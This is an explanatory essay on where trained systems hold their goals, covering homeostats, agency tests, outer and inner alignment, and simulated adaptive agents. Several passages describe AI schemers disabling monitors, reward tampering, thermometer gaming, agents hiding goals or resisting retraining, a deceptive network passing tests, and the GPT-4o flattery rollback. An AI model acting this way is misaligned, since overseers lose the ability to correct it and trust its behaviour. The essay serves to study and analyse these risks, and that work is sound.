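Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value the learner expects in the present situation, and V(s′) is the value it expects in the next one. A mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, which has a reward of 1. If both values start at 0, the error δ is 1, and adding it to V(s) makes the sound predict the cheese. If the same thing happens again, δ is 0, so the mouse learns nothing further, even though it gets as much cheese as before.

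On one view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, reward consists of innate signals from things such as food, sex and injury. This explains the updates, but it makes science and love mere means to those signals. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Alternatively, reward could consist of achieving the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem. But acquiring a new ultimate goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning on this picture needs a target. If that target is another acquired goal, then acquiring it would have needed a target too.

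De Font-Reaulx avoids the regress by treating reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to obtain as much of as it can. The mind learns about basic value from reward signals as it learns about distance from light on the retina. An artificially produced signal is then like an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its source. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without first eating it and regretting it. In the appendix to the slides, de Font-Reaulx says that temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average. If basic value were healthy eating and the signal responded to sugar, learning would settle on the wrong values.

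The regress depends on the assumption that learning serves one of the learner's own goals. Neither Ashby's homeostat nor gradient descent needs such a goal. The homeostat's relays trigger new connections whether or not the machine represents any aim, and its builder sets the limits. In the two-weight network, a program compares x(next) with 3 and changes the weights, so the network acquires its setpoint without having had an earlier one. The chain of explanation continues outside the network, to the designers who chose 3. Evidentialism therefore describes a mind that training might produce, but standard training does not require a network to represent any hidden value behind its rewards.

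### Selection and control

A regulator and the search that produces it both "optimize" in some sense. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, argues that the word covers two kinds of process. A selection process tries a candidate, measures its quality, and tries another. It can try any candidate, earlier trials do not affect the quality of later ones, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile cannot go back and try a different route, and every turn affects which turns are possible afterwards.

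Training is mostly selection, since developers do not mind if the network performs badly for thousands of updates as long as the last version performs well. The frozen two-weight network is a controller, which turns each value of x into the next without comparing alternatives. It returns x to 3 from any starting value, but it is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search.

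Demski thinks the definition leaves out some powerful systems. A plant has no obvious representation of a target, but it achieves complicated ends in complicated surroundings. A guided missile may represent its target's location and still steer by a fixed formula. A chess program combines the two processes, because it searches many possible moves internally to control a game in which it cannot take a move back. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they contain a search of this kind. If so, failing to find a search inside a network would not show that the goal belongs to the training process instead of the network.

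The homeostat falls between the two categories. It resembles selection in that its uniselectors try settings and reject them. But the trials happen to the machine itself, and each starts with the magnets where the last one left them. Training in a simulator is closer to pure selection because developers can reset the simulator after a failure.

Demski admits that he cannot define the boundary between selection and control exactly. Selection usually gets better feedback, but the gradients in neural-network training are noisy, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He prefers to distinguish offline processes, in which only the result matters, from online ones, in which every step counts. Natural selection is a counterexample, since he considers it selection although it happens entirely online. He also considers that selection and control may be two ways of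 analysing the same system. Even so, a search and the controller it produces can have different targets. For example, the frozen network keeps x at 3 although its designers now want 5.

### A causal test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that does not require finding a search or a stored target. It roughly defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

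Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, the probability is 30 per cent. An experimenter could change the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, or put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time. Either change alone makes left the better choice, and a mouse that learned of the change and switched to left would pass the test.

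Kenton and colleagues separate what happens in a single trial from the mechanisms behind it. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese belong to a single trial. The slipperiness of the ice, the usual location of the cheese and the mouse's decision rule are mechanisms. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. The same method can distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which would suggest that it cared about position only as a means to the cheese.

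An existing thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the replacement would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They classify the training process as an agent but, in general, not the frozen policy, which will not adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

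The two-weight network fits this description. If someone reverses the effect of its action, the equation becomes x(next) = x + kx − b. With k at 1 and b at 3, any deviation from 3 doubles at each step. Further training would change k to −1 and b to −3, which returns x to 3. The frozen network therefore fails the test, although the network and its training process together pass it.

Ashby's operator performed nearly the same experiment when he reversed a connection in the homeostat. The machine passed because its uniselectors were free to move, and it would have failed with them disconnected. The causal test is close to a test for ultrastability, and a frozen network usually fails it because, like an ordinary autopilot with reversed ailerons, it cannot change its own connections.

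The frozen network still brings x back from 8 to 3 because of the 3 in its own weights, so failing the test does not show that the setpoint is in the training process. A system can correct a push to x and still be unable to change its method of correction when a reversal of its actions makes that method harmful.

Some frozen networks can do both. The recurrent network on the two-armed bandit passes the causal test because it changes its choice when swapping the levers changes what its actions achieve. A regulator could also pass if it remembered the effect of its last action. Suppose x is 4, the regulator's target is 3, and someone has just reversed its controls. It acts to lower x by 1, and x rises to 5. If the regulator infers the reversal from this, it can act to raise x by 2, and x will fall to 3. Its memory has changed but its weights have not, so the frozen network contains a slow loop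 of its own.

The result of the test therefore depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. In a forum summary of *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller chose. A commenter objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a system together with the process that created it is not a physical system in the ordinary sense. Replying to the same post, Ryan Carey writes that the definition works well on diagrams that already separate mechanisms from single events. He adds that applying it to a physical system would first require knowing what counts as a policy, and asks whether a spinal reflex does.

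Drawing the boundary around the training process may not yield a single goal either. The summary analyses an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design with two components. The critic's objective is to estimate the actual reward for each possible action, and the actor's is to choose actions the critic rates highly. If the effects of actions change, the critic's estimates change, and the actor's choices change only because the estimates have. A model that left out the actor's objective would wrongly imply that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. After training, developers often keep only the actor and discard the critic, the component that responded to changes in reward.

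*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the dependence on the observer further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It describes existing behavioural approaches, which attribute intentions to a system when this helps to explain and predict what it does, and mechanistic approaches, which assume that goals correspond to distinct states inside the model. The two-weight network suggests a limit to this scepticism. Observers may disagree about whether the network has a goal and whether to count its training as part of the system, but once they have chosen a system and a disturbance, whether x returns to 3 does not depend on the observer.

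### Different motivations with the same behaviour

Reversing an action or pushing a variable is easy in a two-weight network. For an advanced language model, the important disturbance may be deployment, which gives the model opportunities that training did not. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict which motivations are likely to survive training and influence what an AI does afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains the reasoning in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are parts of an AI's thinking that affect its actions. The actions a pattern causes during training can lead training to preserve it. The patterns that do most to bring about their own selection are therefore the most likely to influence the AI's behavior in deployment.

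Several kinds of pattern could do this equally well. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers pursue influence in deployment to gain long-term power, which they can use for almost any further goal. Kludges pursue simpler aims that happened to lead to selection in training, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases or telling users what they want to hear.

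Suppose a coding task rewards any program that passes four tests, and the easiest way to pass is to store the four correct answers. A fitness-seeker would store them to get the reward, and a schemer would store them to avoid losing its influence. A kludge might tend to store answers whenever it could see the tests. All of them would earn full reward. If training has a single best behaviour, which the follow-up post assumes, an observer who saw only that behaviour could not tell which motivation had produced it.

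In deployment, the schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, if it could do so safely. The fitness-seeker might interfere with whatever assigned its score. The kludge would probably keep storing answers where tests were visible, but would be unlikely to pursue a strategy with no precedent in its training. The post therefore treats a coherent desire for reward as more serious than a set of bad habits, even when both produce the same cheating today.

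The model narrows the range of goals a network could have learned but doesn't determine which one it did learn. It explains why good performance is weak evidence for any particular goal, but gradient descent can still reach some motivations more easily than others, even when selection favors them equally. The post acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of reflection, which it says might be the main source of AI motivations. People who reason about what they want sometimes change their minds, and an AI might do the same.

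Culture also shapes much of human motivation, in ways that selection in the ancestral environment does not explain. The post predicts something similar for AI systems once they can communicate with one another effectively, keep long-term memories and go on learning after release. The goals of such a system could change even after its developer stopped updating its weights, because its memory and its exchanges with other systems would continue to affect what it pursued.

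## What each answer implies for outer and inner alignment

A trained network can behave badly because of a mistake at any point between the designers' wish and the network's actions. Suppose designers want to keep greenhouse seedlings healthy, so they train a network to switch the heater on and off. A program reads a thermometer in the air and gives a reward of 1 for every minute that the reading is between 18 and 22°C. When training ends, the designers freeze the network and let it control the heater.

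### Six faults in a greenhouse

The designers may have chosen the wrong variable. If the seedlings depend on root temperature, warm air does not guarantee healthy plants. Or air temperature may be the right variable but have the wrong limits, because this species grows best between 12 and 16°C. Both are failures of outer alignment, since a network that met the training target perfectly would still harm the seedlings.

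A faulty thermometer is harder to classify. If it hangs in the sun and reads 5 degrees too high, the program rewards the network for keeping the air between 13 and 17°C. If the training target is whatever the program scores as success, this is another outer failure. But a designer who thinks of the target as the written rule would say that the rule was fine and the network failed to follow it. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) separates the mathematical idea of a loss from the physical process that computes it, and here the two give different scores for the same air temperature.

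A reward function can also measure the right variable accurately but reward the wrong relation. Suppose the program gives a point for each degree the heater brings the air closer to 20°C and subtracts nothing when the air cools. A network that holds the air at 20°C earns nothing, while one that repeatedly lets it cool to 10°C and reheats it to 20°C earns 10 points per cycle. This is also an outer alignment failure, even though each point rewards something the designers like.

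In other cases the reward is right, but the network's behaviour works only under the conditions of training. Suppose the network was trained in winter, when it was always 5°C outside, and running the heater half the time warms the greenhouse by 15 degrees. A network that did this without consulting the thermometer would keep the air at 20°C and earn full reward. On a spring day at 15°C, the same habit would heat the greenhouse to 30°C. Inner alignment is a match between the training target and a learned goal, but this network has no learned goal. It has failed to generalise, which doesn't fit well under either outer or inner misalignment.

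Finally, the network may have learned a goal of its own. Suppose it also receives readings from a soil probe, and the soil was always 2 degrees cooler than the air during training. The network could have earned full reward by keeping the soil at 18°C. If the designers later lay a heating cable under the beds, a network with this goal will let the air grow cold because the soil is warm enough. If the cable fails, it will turn the heater up until the soil is back at 18°C. This is an inner alignment failure, even though the network regulates competently.

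An outer failure and an inner failure can cancel each other. If the seedlings needed warm roots all along, the network that regulates the soil temperature will serve them better than one that regulates the air temperature. The plants are healthy even though the training objective doesn't match the original wish (an outer failure) and the network's goal doesn't match the training objective (an inner failure). Neither label compares the final behaviour with the original wish.

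### Whether to divide the problem

The case for dividing alignment into outer and inner parts is mainly practical. Developers write the reward and can examine it before training, but they have much less control over what a network learns. So it seems sensible to find a reward that expresses what people want, and then to make the network adopt it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quotes, mostly uses the two terms for this strategy. He does not think one can generally look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, later wrote that they presuppose this two-step strategy, and he called that the biggest mistake in how he and his co-authors had framed them.

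Turner rejects the strategy. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he reduced alignment to the single question of how to grow good cognition inside the trained agent. This question differs from inner alignment as researchers usually define it, which he also rejects because he does not want the agent to adopt the reward or loss as its goal.

One of Turner's arguments concerns an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its designers write a program that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they succeed in making the AI care about those estimates, but it does not care about diamonds. The AI therefore has a reason to look for any plan that would fool the program into giving a higher estimate, and Turner is 95 per cent confident that every outer objective of this kind contains errors that such a plan could exploit. The designers would then have to make their program withstand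 a very capable system that they had built to search for its mistakes.

He also denies that a reward has to describe the finished goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it just for lifting its front paws. That isn't the behaviour the trainer ultimately wants, but rewarding it helps to produce that behaviour. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue.

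Turner's third argument is that human values are inner alignment failures, measured against the brain's reward circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends is not trying to set off those circuits, although earlier rewards helped to form his values. Turner concludes that insisting on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced such values. He estimates that this is about one bit of evidence against dividing alignment into outer and inner parts, enough to double the odds against that division.

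Turner would ask which values the AI should have and which rewards would produce them. By that standard, the network that keeps the soil warm succeeds if the seedlings need warm soil. Both questions still need answers, and the second is hard because nobody can reliably predict which values a sequence of rewards will produce. Turner regards this as the main bottleneck. He also accepts that for a game such as chess, where a program can check exactly who has won, it is fine to reward winning and leave the details to training.

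The disagreement is smaller under a looser definition that Hubinger gave Turner privately. Under it, a reward for collecting gold coins describes an agent that wants gold coins, and training succeeds if it produces such an agent. Turner imagines watching a robot through one-way glass and rewarding it when it reaches a coin. The robot could deceive him by putting a screen in the window, but a robot that wanted coins would have no reason to. In a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his view, he agrees that the reward does not strictly have to withstand such tricks. He would still expect to need more training data, for instance to rule out a robot that also wants silver coins.

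### An agent that keeps its reward function

In both of these positions, reward is used only during training, and a frozen network runs without it. Byrnes uses the terms for a different design. His *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) is about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI of broad, human-level ability that would learn roughly as he thinks the brain does.

This agent would have a reward function that people write in code, comparable to innate drives such as pain and hunger. It would also have a value function, which learns from experience to predict how much reward a plan will bring. The agent carries out plans that the value function rates highly. Outer alignment is then the match between the designers' intentions and the reward function, and inner alignment is the match between the reward function and the value function.

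The same human behaviour can get different labels under the two usages. In the evolutionary parallel that Hubinger and colleagues draw, natural selection corresponds to training, so a couple who use contraception are misaligned with the criterion that selected their ancestors. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to the code, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to training. If innate drives reward sex and companionship rather than reproduction, the couple's wishes may match their reward function. An inner mismatch would be more like a child longing for a dish that turns out to taste foul. The first mouthful would begin to correct that mistake, because the child's reward function is still working.

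Byrnes's agent therefore has setpoints at two levels. The value function steers behaviour, and the reward function keeps correcting the value function after the designers release the agent. In this respect the agent is more like Ashby's kitten, where both loops pass through the animal, than like a frozen network whose training program is on another computer.

The inner gap can arise in several ways. A value function that assigns low value to lying and one that assigns low value only to getting caught may fit the same history of rewards. The agent may also attribute a reward to the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of a man who is punched by a woman, mistakes her for her identical twin, and afterwards feels nervous around the twin. In both cases learning fails even though the reward is correct, so both count as inner misalignment.

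Reward tampering does not fit neatly into the division between outer and inner alignment. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high rating to a plan to break into the reward function and set it to the maximum. A low rating would be a wrong prediction, which is inner misalignment by definition, but it is the rating the designers would want. Byrnes therefore sets the two labels aside and asks whether each change to the value function brings it closer to the designers' intentions, a test similar to Turner's standard. He still calls the two-part division an excellent starting point.

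The distinction between outer and inner alignment also fails if the reward depends on what the agent is thinking. For example, designers might use a program that inspects the agent's plans and lowers the reward when they involve deceit. The program acts through the reward function, but it does so by reading what the agent has learned, so a fault in it could count as either an outer or an inner alignment failure. Byrnes thinks such methods are valuable because they connect the designers' intentions directly to the agent's learned goals.

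His account also weakens Turner's argument about the soldier. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that compassion is part of the human reward function, and that merely thinking about someone's suffering can trigger it. If he is right, the soldier's devotion to his friends may partly reflect his reward function instead of departing from it.

### After the designers freeze the weights

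Once the weights are frozen, training no longer corrects the network, so repairing the reward no longer affects it. Whether other repairs help depends on what the network learned. In the greenhouse with the sunny thermometer, suppose the network uses that thermometer and has learned to hold its reading at 20°C, which keeps the air at 15°C. If the designers move the thermometer into the shade, the network will warm the air to 20°C without further training. But if the network has its own accurate thermometer, it will have learned to hold that one at 15°C, and moving the other will change nothing.

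A perfect copy of the training target can also go out of date. The two-weight network had no outer or inner alignment failure when training ended, but its target stayed at 3 after its designers began to want 5.

On the other hand, freezing protects a good goal from a flawed reward. Byrnes describes training as making an agent's desires match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's errors. If human approval is part of the reward, an agent whose desires match the reward closely enough might threaten people to make them approve. Stopping the updates earlier could leave the agent wanting to do the work that earned their approval.

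Byrnes considers this for an agent that stops updating its desires but keeps learning facts. He thinks stopping all updates to desires at a fixed time is too crude, and even if it works, new knowledge can cause trouble. Suppose the agent wants to do what its owner wants, and at first it assumes the owner has consistent wishes. Later it learns that people have contradictory wishes that vary with their circumstances. The goal has the same wording, but it is no longer clear what would satisfy it. The agent may have been helpful for years before the problem arose.

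### When training continues

Continued training would correct the habit of running the heater half the time. On the first warm day, the air would rise above 22°C, the reward would fall, and the updates would favour running the heater less. Continued training would also tend to change the goal of warm soil once the heating cable had made the soil temperature differ from the air temperature.

The same process can teach the network to regulate the thermometer instead of the greenhouse. Suppose the heater has a movable vent, and the network happens to point it at the thermometer. The reading reaches 20°C while the seedlings are at 8°C, and the network gets full reward. If the designers also penalize fuel use, heating only the thermometer gets more reward than heating the whole greenhouse, so further training will strengthen this behavior even if the network does not understand the reward.

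An agent that does understand the reward, and wants as much of it as possible, may be able to tamper with the physical process that produces it. Turner argues that penalties for tampering may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose honest work earns 1 point a day, while tampering loses the agent 100 points on the first day but then lets it give itself 10 points a day. By the 13th day, tampering has earned 20 points in total and honest work 13. This argument doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is healthy seedlings, because tampering would gain it nothing it wanted.

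A capable agent might also prevent its goals from changing. Byrnes compares this to how he has never tried cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. An AI could avoid situations where reward would alter its desires, or change its own learning rate. That would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. So continued training can reliably correct the agent only while it is unable or unwilling to interfere. Byrnes expects early training to depend on the agent's incompetence and later training to depend on its consent, and he calls the handoff between them terrifying.

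He also suggests a compromise between freezing and continuing, based on a hypothesis about human compassion. He proposes that the brain learns to recognise suffering from people who are physically present, using built-in detectors for faces, voices and touch. When nobody is there, this learning stops, but what the person has learned still affects how they feel about people they only think about. In his example, an all-powerful being offers his spouse a small bubble tea in return for destroying a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. An AI whose reward depended only on its visible behaviour might instead learn from each undetected offence that such offences bring reward.

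Byrnes's proposal resembles ultrastability in that the parameters change only under certain conditions. But in Ashby's model they change after a failure, whereas in Byrnes's they change when the evidence is good. In the greenhouse, the designers could allow updates only on days when somebody had checked the thermometer by hand. The network would learn more slowly, but the vent trick would gain nothing on the days when updates were allowed.

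### Developers as a further loop

Developers add another layer of feedback when they watch what a network does and, if they dislike it, change the reward or the training environment and train again. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop. His example is a boat in the video game *Coast Runners* that collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Its developers could add rewards for passing points along the course, or remove the objects that gave it points for spinning. This loop around training regulates the developers' judgement of the result by altering the training target.

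Large companies do this with models that are already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's tests and in trials with users, but none of the tests that decided its release measured flattery.

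Users' approval was a poor stand-in for the quality of the answers, so the training fault looks like an outer alignment failure. OpenAI's tests had a similar gap, and the outermost loop corrected nothing until complaints supplied the missing measurement. The company then restored an earlier version of the model, so the network did not have to correct its own behaviour.

Developers can repair a fault somewhere other than where it occurred, just as the homeostat's uniselector compensated for a connection it could not reach. If they found that their greenhouse network had learned to regulate soil temperature, they might add a reward for warm air on days when the soil was already warm. They would be changing the reward to correct an inner failure, so fixing the behaviour this way would not prove that the old reward had been misspecified.

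Byrnes expects this loop to fail once an AI can plan around it. A person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings lunch. Similarly, an AI that expected its developers to shut it down or retrain it could prepare, for instance by hiding its goals. The developers would then be regulating how the AI appeared to them. This forecast depends on the AI having goals that extend into the future and an accurate picture of its developers, both of which the network in the greenhouse lacks.

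### Predictions for a frozen network

The greenhouse example can also distinguish the four possible locations of the setpoint. Suppose that during training the outside air was 5°C, the soil was 2 degrees cooler than the greenhouse air, and the network could see a screen that always showed the scoring program's target of 20°C. Four frozen networks all keep the air at 20°C under these conditions. The designers then change one condition at a time.

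| Location of the setpoint | Outside air rises to 15°C | A cable makes the soil 4 degrees warmer than the air | The screen changes to 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the training process: the network runs the heater half the time | Air reaches 30°C | Air stays at 20°C | Air stays at 20°C |
| A copy in the network: it regulates the air | Air stays at 20°C | Air stays at 20°C | Air stays at 20°C |
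| A different setpoint in the network: it keeps the soil at 18°C | Air stays at 20°C | Air falls to 14°C | Air stays at 20°C |
| In the training signal: the network follows the screen | Air stays at 20°C | Air stays at 20°C | Air rises to 25°C |

Each network requires a different precaution. Designers can guard against the fixed habit by training in many kinds of weather. If the network has copied the target, its safety depends on whether the target was right and remains so. To guard against the goal of warm soil, designers need training examples in which soil and air temperatures differ. A network that follows the screen is easy to redirect, so designers have to control who can change the number.

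Real tests would give less clear results. A network with enough habits could behave like one with a copy of the target under any conditions that resembled its training. The cable test works only because somebody suspected the soil, and a network might have learned to regulate something nobody had thought to vary. A network that follows the training signal might also look for it somewhere other than the screen.

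A deceptive network could invalidate the comparison. If it wanted warm soil but expected its designers to retrain it for letting the air cool, it would keep the air at 20°C during the test with the cable. It would let the air cool to 14°C only after concluding that nobody would correct it.

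## Simulated agents with built-in needs and learned behaviour

The greenhouse networks are imaginary, and what each one regulates was part of the example. Researchers have built working agents for which this is almost as easy to identify. Most of them operate in simulated worlds, and each has an internal variable, such as the activity of a neuron, that controls how its connections change. The agent therefore contains the slow loop that a separate training program would otherwise supply.

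### Inherited evaluations and learned actions

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether an agent could learn with natural selection as its only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, trees to hide in, and walls. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent perceives into a move. The agent inherits this network's starting weights, and learning changes them during its life. The evaluation network turns the same inputs into a single number that rates the agent's situation. The agent inherits this network's weights too, but they stay fixed during its life.

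The agent learns by comparing successive ratings:

r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

The learning rule makes the last move more likely in similar situations if r is positive and less likely if r is negative.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and published the code. Their agents receive 28 inputs, including signals for the nearest plant, carnivore or tree in each of four directions, and the agent's own energy and health. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, so an agent with full energy can make 333 moves before it starves. A plant restores all of an agent's energy, and an agent with enough energy can reproduce.

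A plant's signal gets stronger as the agent approaches, from 0.67 at three squares away to 0.83 at two. If an evaluation network gives this signal a weight of 2, that step raises the signal's contribution to the network's rating from 1.33 to 1.67, so the agent learns to approach plants. With a weight of −2, the same step lowers the rating, so the agent learns to avoid plants, which are its food.

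Even the first network may be a poor guide. If the agent eats the only plant in view, the signal disappears and the rating falls. The learning rule would then discourage the step that fed the agent, unless the evaluation network also gave enough weight to energy. Selection favours agents that survive and reproduce, but the learning rule responds only to the ratings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent as maximising its expected survival, which is accurate only to the extent that its inherited ratings track survival.

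Ackley and Littman found that more populations lasted to the end of the simulation with learning and evolution together than with either alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals or statistical tests and leaves out the learning rates. They ran 4,000 trials of each version, starting all versions from the same conditions. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

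| What could change the agents' behaviour | Mean survival in steps | Trials still running at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither (random moves) | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning gave an advantage of about 60 steps over learning alone, several times what chance variation would explain. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Two thousand steps may be too few for selection to improve a population, while an agent that learns can benefit within its own lifetime.

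The form of the networks made a larger difference. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also built agents from short lists of graded if-then rules. With learning alone, these populations survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural agents with both learning and evolution. But the rule lists replaced both the evaluation network and the action network, so the comparison does not show whether the agents had better ratings or learned more from them.

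Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far past the original time limit, until it died out. Over more than three million steps, two effects changed the relation between ratings and actions. One was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes innate. Early agents had to learn to approach plants, and they did so because their evaluation networks rated plants highly. Agents born with some tendency to approach plants had an advantage, so selection built the tendency into the inherited action network.

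The other effect was shielding. Once agents are born with good habits, they depend less on what they learn, so a mutation that spoils the evaluation network does them little harm. Such mutations can accumulate while the population continues to do well. An agent might flee carnivores from birth even though its evaluation network rates them favourably.

An observer who inferred that agent's ratings from its behaviour would get them backwards. The mismatch would matter if the world changed and the inborn habits stopped working, because learning would then push the agent towards whatever its neglected evaluation network rated highly. In the inner misalignment that Hubinger and colleagues describe, good behaviour in training hides a goal that already guides the network. Through shielding, good behaviour can also protect a bad criterion that has little influence at the time.

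### A robot with swapped sensors

The limits in an ultrastable system can also apply to the neurons that produce its behaviour. In Di Paolo's 2000 simulation of a robot that steers towards lights, each neuron's activity is an essential variable. A neuron's connections can change only when its activity is too high or too low.

Di Paolo evolved the robots to reach lights with normal sensors and to keep internal change to a minimum. He then swapped a robot's left and right sensors, following the psychologist J. G. Taylor's work on people who adapt to reversed vision. The robot turned away from lights, its neurons became unstable, and its connections began to change. Eventually it approached lights again. Di Paolo had not selected the robots for recovering from a swap, and no part of the robot measured its distance from the light.

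A much simpler robot can show why this works and how it could fail. Let x be the angle of the lamp to the right of the robot's heading, in degrees. A neuron receives a steady input of 10 and a sensor signal s, which is x normally and −x after the swap. Its activity is:

a = 10 + ws

The robot turns right by a − 10 degrees, so it turns left when a is below 10. The connection w can change only when a is below 3 or above 17.

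With w at 0.5 and the lamp 8 degrees to the right, the activity is 14 and the robot turns 4 degrees towards the lamp. After the swap, the activity is 6 and the robot turns 4 degrees away from the lamp, which leaves it at 12 degrees. The next turn leaves it at 18. The activity then falls to 1, which is outside its limits, so w changes. A new value of −0.3 gives an activity of 15.4, which is within the limits, and the robot turns 5.4 degrees towards the lamp. From then on, the angle shrinks by 30 per cent at each step.

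But a new value of 0 would also end the changes. The activity would be 10, in the middle of its range, and the robot would never turn towards the lamp again. Activity within the limits therefore does not show whether the robot has recovered its behaviour or stopped responding to light.

Di Paolo later cautioned that internal stability need not accompany useful behaviour. Evolution had linked stable activity with light-seeking in his robots, but it could have linked it with light avoidance instead. Swapping the sensors would then have triggered changes that restored avoidance. He and Hiroyuki Iizuka later tried to strengthen the link between stability and useful behaviour.

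Repeated changes in conditions pose a further difficulty. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which builds on Di Paolo's model, examines whether internal instability could be a general mechanism for switching between behaviours after an agent has adapted. If instability were the only such mechanism, the agent would have to lose its stability before every switch. An agent with a suitable memory could recognise a familiar condition and change its behaviour before losing stability, as the recurrent network on the two-armed bandit does after a few failures.

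Izquierdo, Aguilera and Beer (2013), in *Analysis of Ultrastability in Small Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned to ultrastability in small networks whose activity feeds back on itself. With a single neuron of this kind, it is possible to calculate which connections would survive. Suppose its activity y follows:

y(next) = tanh(wy)

The function tanh flattens out near −1 and 1. If w is between −1 and 1, the activity y dies away to 0. If w is greater than 1, the neuron has two resting states of equal size, one positive and one negative. If w is less than −1, the activity settles into alternating between a positive and a negative value of equal size. Suppose the connection changes whenever the size of y is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The activity can stay within these limits only if w is between about 1.01 and 1.37 or between about −1.37 and −1.01, so a search would end in one of those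 two bands.

The limits therefore allow both a steady neuron and one that keeps switching sign. Even in the positive band, the limits don't determine which resting state the neuron settles into, because that depends on where it starts. If positive activity turned a robot right and negative activity turned it left, the same surviving connection could turn the robot either way.

### The homeostat as a light-seeking robot

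Di Paolo's robot changes its connections by a rule that Ashby's machine did not have. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, tested whether the unmodified homeostat could control a simulated robot. Adding units made the machine slower to reach equilibrium, and removing internal connections made it faster. This agrees with Ashby's expectation that random search slows down when more parts have to work together.

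Battle applied what he had learned from simulations to his later physical robot and removed the connections between its two motor units. Each unit could then affect the other only by moving the robot, which changed what the photocells detected.

The robot's behaviour depended on ten connection values, and the random search could change only four. Battle fixed the two missing connections at 0, each motor's feedback to itself at −0.7, and the inputs that signalled insufficient light at 1. In the configuration that circled the lamp, the pushes on the left and right motors were:

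left push = −0.7L + 0.10p − 0.72q
right push = −0.7R + 0.34p + 0.10q

L and R are the motor outputs, and p and q are the signals from the left and right photocells. Battle's equations balance when L is −1, R is −0.1, p is about −0.47 and q is about 0.91. The terms for the left motor are then 0.70, −0.05 and −0.65, which add up to 0, so the motor's speed stays constant. While the lamp stays in the same position relative to the robot, the signals don't change and the motors keep driving the robot in a circle.

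The search found the values 0.10, 0.34, −0.72 and 0.10. Battle set everything else, including the rule that illumination must not fall below 0.1. Because illumination decreases with the square of the distance, this rule sets a maximum distance from the lamp, but the robot regulates its distance only by regulating the light it receives. If the lamp were four times as bright, the robot could go twice as far away.

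Battle's robot supports Ashby's speculation in a limited sense. With the help of its fixed recovery behaviours, it can find connections that keep it near a lamp. But it needs only a minimum level of light, so it gains nothing by moving closer once it is above that level.

### Networks that change how they learn

A classifier has no body, but its outputs can affect its own operation. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. The images it sees and the labels it gives them can excite or inhibit its neurons, which changes their learning rate, or step size.

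The experiments changed the correct labels during training, for instance by swapping two of them, so the network had to give familiar pictures different labels. The homeostatic network adapted to these changes better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed most often.

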